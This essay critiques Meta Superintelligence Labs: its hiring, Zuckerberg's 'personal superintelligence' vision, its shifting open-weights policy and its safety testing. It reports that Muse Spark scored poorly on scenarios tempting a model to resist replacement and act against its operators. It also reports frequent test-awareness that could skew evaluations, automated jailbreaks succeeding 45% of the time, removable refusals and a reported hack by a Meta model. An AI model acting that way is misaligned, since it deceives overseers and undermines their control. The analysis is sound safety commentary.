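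Meta found it harder to keep the recruits than to hire them. Gizmodo's *No Amount of Money Can Make People Want to Work for Zuck* cited a Financial Times report that some had threatened to quit within days of arriving, and that Meta was promoting people to keep them. Its main example was Zhao, by then the lab's chief scientist. In the last week of August, Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, described a division split into four teams only weeks after its launch, with hiring frozen. Some observers thought the new structure might bring focus. Two days later, Field (2025), in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, reported on early departures and asked whether Zuckerberg could keep the talent he had bought. These were bad signs, but a few resignations in the first two months are weak evidence of what the remaining researchers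 could build.

### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg explained the lab's purpose in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He claimed that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give each person an AI that knows them deeply, understands their goals and helps them reach those goals. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating things and connecting with each other. Glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears would give the AI the context it needs.

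The following week Mowshowitz wrote that Zuckerberg seemed to think superintelligence "means really cool smart glasses and optimizing the Reels algorithm" (Reels are Instagram's short videos). He wondered whether Zuckerberg was lying, had sincerely misunderstood the idea, or was choosing to misunderstand it. In his view, a real superintelligence would not just be a better assistant in an otherwise unchanged world.

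His main objection was that a builder's intentions do not decide how people use what he builds. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer had also argued that if Zuckerberg really gives everyone superintelligence, it hardly matters what he would like them to do with it. Some will use it to automate other people's work because it is profitable. The automation that the letter attributes to Meta's rivals could then come about through millions of separate decisions, without central direction. Mowshowitz thought that people who expect the world to stay recognisable after giving everyone a superintelligence, with no constraints on its use, are not taking the idea seriously.

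The letter has no obvious answer to the competition between AI owners that Mowshowitz fears, though it needs one. Spreading power widely is a natural response to worries about central control, but it does nothing to slow that competition.

Mowshowitz half hoped that Zuckerberg did not mean the word "superintelligence" literally. He would be only slightly sad to see Meta improve its videos and sell glasses with a better assistant, but if it built an actual superintelligence, "presumably everyone dies". He was annoyed by the damage to the word. Warnings about superintelligence are hard to understand if the word has come to mean a good gadget. When The Free Press, an online publication, asked several people what superintelligence was, Mowshowitz found technology executives happily adopting Zuckerberg's version. One respondent said that superintelligence was in many ways already here.

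Sincere misunderstanding fits the evidence least well of the three explanations Mowshowitz offered. CBS News reported in *Mark Zuckerberg touts the potential of "personal superintelligence" — and glasses* that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that teaches itself and surpasses human cognition, which is close to what Mowshowitz means by it. Three months earlier, Patel had told Zuckerberg about the theory of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and makes years of progress in weeks or months. Zuckerberg called it "pretty compelling" and said it was one reason Meta was building coding agents.

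Zuckerberg expected slower change than the theory predicts, because power supplies, permits, buildings and new chips all take time, and people need time to learn each new system. He gave the example of Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate the invention of experiments. The team already had more good ideas than it could test, because it lacked computing power and each test needs at least hundreds of thousands of users. More ideas from an AI would not help until they were better than the best human ones. If most of the economy works like that team, people could still be spending time on Instagram after superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz thinks this picture ignores what machines of that ability would do. The two men disagree more about how much the physical world would slow such machines than about what "superintelligence" means. The advertising example does not test how much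 they would be slowed, because the AI's ideas in it are still no better than people's.

Zuckerberg was also promoting Meta's smart glasses. Meta published its quarterly results on the same day as the letter, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that he told investors on the results call that people without smart glasses might one day be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage". He had reason to talk about a product rather than the end of work, which customers do not want to hear about, because shareholders had just watched the company spend billions on researchers. Goldman (2025) found the pitch underwhelming next to the money behind it. That mismatch is easier to explain if Zuckerberg was describing only the part of his plan that would appeal to investors and customers. Mowshowitz's complaint about the word still stands on this reading, and is perhaps more serious, since Zuckerberg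 would then have known better.

### What the lab produced

Meta released Muse Spark, the lab's first model, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo. It was strong on health questions and image understanding but weaker at coding. If the earlier estimate for Maverick is right, Meta's claimed tenfold reduction in compute implies a training run of about 2 × 10^23 operations or fewer. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July.

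Those strengths suit the letter well. An assistant in a pair of glasses has to understand what the wearer is looking at, and people ask personal assistants about their health. Coding matters more for AI that speeds up AI research, which Zuckerberg had also talked about. He had told Patel that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own model development. A weak coding model does not rule that out, because he had also said that Meta's teams should use a rival's model, such as Anthropic's Claude, where it was better. But Meta would then depend on a competitor for the most important tool in the race to superintelligence, and Zuckerberg has spent years trying to escape that sort of dependence.

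Kahn's verdict on Muse Spark suggests that Meta has made real progress, at least in ability, towards rejoining the better group of AI companies, as Mowshowitz had said it could. It is unclear how much of the recovery is due to the new recruits, since Meta was also adding computing power. A good model also does not repair trust by itself.

Zuckerberg's goal has barely changed. In August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay which, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), again promised a highly personal AI that would fuel individual achievement.

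## Meta's safety record and its changing policy on open weights

Mowshowitz also objected to the terms of Llama 4's licence, writing that Meta should "be open, or be closed." The licence restricted use by large companies, required anyone building on the model to put "Llama" in the product's name, and prohibited a list of uses. European companies got no licence. He expected foreign companies and governments, especially China's, to ignore these restrictions, which would then handicap only the firms that followed them.

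The licence did very little for safety, because a contract does not deter somebody who is planning a crime. It made more sense commercially, since Meta's large competitors do obey licences and Meta had reason not to give them an expensive model for free.

Mowshowitz also found the safety testing too narrow. The outside firm Virtue AI had tried to make the Llama 4 models misbehave and reported noticeable weaknesses, along with a tendency to refuse harmless requests. But as far as he could tell, it had tested only for everyday harms, not for whether the models could help someone cause a catastrophe or what they would do after a hostile user had retrained them. He presumed the main protection was that the models were not capable enough to cause new trouble. That was probably true of Scout and Maverick, but it would no longer be true if Meta's models got much better.

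### From open to closed and partly back

In its July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta promised to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, otherwise scathing about the letter, called this "one glimmer of foresight".

Meta's next big model, Muse Spark, was closed. When it launched in April 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark 1.2, released in early August, was also closed. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* warned readers used to Llama that there was nothing to download.

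Days later, Meta changed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced those weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear that Muse Spark Open is the same model under a new name.

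| Date | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open weights, Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| Early August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, renamed Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Muse Model License |

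Meta already had better models when it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It had released version 1.3 at the start of September and Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model, three days before the weights. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, at Muse Wonder's launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights. The following week, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang had cited security and performance.

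Meta has therefore only partly reversed its open-weights policy. It keeps its best model closed and releases an older or smaller one, which is close to the selective approach of Zuckerberg's that Mowshowitz found fairly reasonable early in 2024. But delaying a release does not limit how capable the models Meta eventually releases can be.

The licence for Muse Spark Open would also displease both people who want the model to be open and people who want it closed. It has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers", but evidently not all, use the model for free. Muse Glimmer's licence has no such terms.

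### Why the policy kept changing

Zuckerberg cited safety in 2025 as the reason for the change in policy, and Meta's own tests of Muse Spark gave the company some grounds for caution. But safety alone does not explain why Meta opened the weights of a later version of the same model six months after the first.

Financial incentives explain more of the change in policy. In 2024 Zuckerberg could argue that Meta lost little by giving models away because it did not sell access to them, but now it does. Customers who let Meta train on what they sent could use Muse Spark 1.2 for $0.10 per million input tokens. The standard price was $1.25, based on DataNorth's figure of a 12.5-times discount. Other companies can serve an open model to the same customers, so Meta now loses some business with each open release. It also has more spending to recover. Meta expected capital expenditure of $115 billion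 to $135 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion the year before (The Next Web, 2026). The Next Web took the closed launch as a sign that Meta thought it was in a race and could not risk falling much further behind.

Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg justified the return to open models by presenting them as critical to challenging China's DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models had come uncomfortably close to the American frontier. The technology writer M.G. Siegler saw room for Meta because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not fully committed to open models at the frontier, although Muse Glimmer was well behind even Meta's own best model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) attributed the announcement to a struggling AI strategy.

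The patriotic and commercial explanations are compatible, and together they explain the sequence of events better than safety does. Muse Spark 1.2 was one of several good closed models, but once Meta released the weights, it could advertise the model as the most capable American open one. A release made out of self-interest can still be safe, but whether it is depends on the testing.

### What Meta tests for now

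Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta describes an outcome it wants to prevent and the ways a model might help cause it. For example, a model might guide a small group with little skill through complex laboratory work.

Meta then rates the model's risk. The rating is "high" if deploying the model could substantially contribute to one of these scenarios, and "moderate or lower" if it could not. It is "critical" if the model would be dangerous even to keep developing, or would uniquely enable a catastrophe in a way Meta could not prevent. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. It normally bases the initial rating on a version without safeguards, the kind of test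 Mowshowitz asked for in 2024.

Under the framework, either the chief AI officer, Wang, or a director of alignment and risk who reports to him can approve a release. Wang also runs the lab that builds the models, so he has an obvious interest in the decision. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This is an improvement, but Zuckerberg controls the company and so has a large say in who the directors are.

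Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the process worked for the lab's first model. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it rated the model high-risk. It then trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect people who kept trying. On one set of hazardous biology questions, the finished model refused 98 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.4 and 59 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and launched the model in its Meta AI assistant.

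Meta rated the other two risks, hacking and loss of control, moderate or lower from the start. Muse Spark solved 65 percent of the hacking exercises in a test called Cybench, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta argued that the model could not escape oversight because it was not good enough at long, independent technical work or at pursuing a hidden aim while doing another job.

Meta also published results that make Muse Spark look bad. In staged situations that tempt a model to act against the people running it, for example to avoid being replaced, Muse Spark scored 47.7, where lower is better, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got past Muse Spark's general content rules 45 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing these results counts in Meta's favour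 after the selective presentation of Llama 4's scores, because a company that wanted only to advertise its model would have left them out.

The most awkward finding was that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model examined by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users, which would make the test results less reliable. The framework lists this ability among those that could leave Meta unable to judge a model before release.

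Meta followed up and found that the model's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which bore on dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. In Meta's own tests for dangerous abilities, Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested. This is fairly reassuring, but only if the model writes down what it notices. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

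### Opening a model after a high-risk rating

Meta now tests its models for catastrophic misuse without their safeguards and explains its decision at length. For a closed model, this is a serious answer to the complaint about Llama 4. But in 2025 Mowshowitz had relied on the presumption that Meta's models were too weak to be dangerous, and a year later Meta could not presume this about Muse Spark because of its own findings.

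The safeguards that made Muse Spark acceptable are much less effective for a model that people can download. Meta cannot watch for suspicious users on computers it doesn't run. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta advertises that it fits on two Apple desktop machines with a combined terabyte of memory. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but an owner can remove them with further training. Further training is also one of the main legitimate reasons to want an open model, and Meta directs developers to software for this.

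Meta reported that it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta may have good evidence for this. "Could not rule out" was a cautious standard, and better tests might have shown that the model adds little to what an attacker can already do. But the announcement mentioned only "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and did not explain how they would hold up if someone with the weights tried to remove them. It referred readers to a shorter document for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon.

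Outside experts should have had the evidence on Muse Spark Open before its release, when their objections could still have changed the decision, because Meta cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. Meta dated the full report on the original Muse Spark 20 days after that model's launch, but the delay did little harm because the company could have withdrawn or restricted the model if readers had found a serious mistake.

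### Two failures outside the laboratory

The framework deals only with catastrophes, and two episodes raise doubts about how carefully Meta handles other harms. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

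Meta's rules for its chatbot were themselves at fault, and seeing this required no progress in AI research. The episode is therefore rather strong evidence about Meta's judgement, at least under the management of that time. It tells us little about Meta's technical ability, as it might have if the chatbot had broken the rules, which would have shown how hard these systems are to control.

The other episode came a year later. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. The incident shows that a model can do real damage to outsiders while its developer rates the catastrophic risk as acceptable. It does not prove that Meta's April rating for cyberattacks was wrong, because the thresholds concern attacks that cause mass casualties or significant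 financial loss, and Meta had released newer models since. Meta has promised in the framework to update a model's safety report promptly if a major incident changes its assessment of the risk.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Meta published the essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss, and the essay bases its theory of safety on that worry.

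He starts from the fact that people want incompatible things, so no technical method can align one AI with all of them. Whoever controls a single dominant system, or the system itself, will put some people's values above others'. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he wrote. Democracies handle conflicting interests by dividing power so that people and institutions can check each other, and he wants to do the same with AI. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Similarly, the sole owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

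On this view, the most dangerous thing an AI company can do is build a very powerful model and keep it for itself, even if its reasons sound responsible. Zuckerberg also asks why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant are rushing to build it, which is a fair question for Meta's rivals. Anyone who would rather trust a few careful companies has to explain what would keep those companies careful once nobody could challenge them.

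The newsletter Platformer found that some of the essay's proposals, including faster approval for data centres and export controls that hold back Chinese competitors, "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". That is a reason to check the argument closely, but not to reject it.

The argument supports wide access to AI better than it supports open weights. Everybody could have a superintelligent lawyer through a service that Meta runs, much as they have WhatsApp. Open weights add protection against Meta, which could otherwise raise the price or cut people off. But Zuckerberg admits that history is little help on biological weapons, and he proposes to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, which Meta could not do for open models it had already released.

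A deeper problem is that the lawyers keep each other in check only if each works for its client, and Mowshowitz had argued in 2023 that nobody knows how to reliably make an AI do this. If the systems do not obey, distributing them widely gives more people an AI they cannot control. Several uncontrolled systems might still check each other, but that would not make them protect people.

Zuckerberg answers that people will not adopt agents they do not trust. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal superintelligences, developers will by then have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. But wide use would not prove that these agents serve their users well, just as it does not prove that Meta's feeds do. Users can also judge only the behaviour they see. An AI that recognises when people are checking on it could gain the trust of billions without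 deserving it, and Apollo's finding about Muse Spark suggests that such recognition is already common.

He is more candid about AI that improves itself. He accepts that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for several companies to reach that stage at about the same time, while people direct the "significant majority" of the world's AI computing towards their own goals. His own figure shows how large that majority would have to be. If a system with a share *s* of all computing power uses it 100 times as well as everybody else, it outweighs them when

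100*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/101

which is just under 1 percent. People could control 99 percent of the computing power and still have less effective intelligence on their side. The balance would hold only if the improvement spread to everyone else before the system could use its lead. Zuckerberg observes that AI companies now copy each other's innovations within months, but a system that improves itself may not need months, and it would have no obvious reason to share what it had learned.
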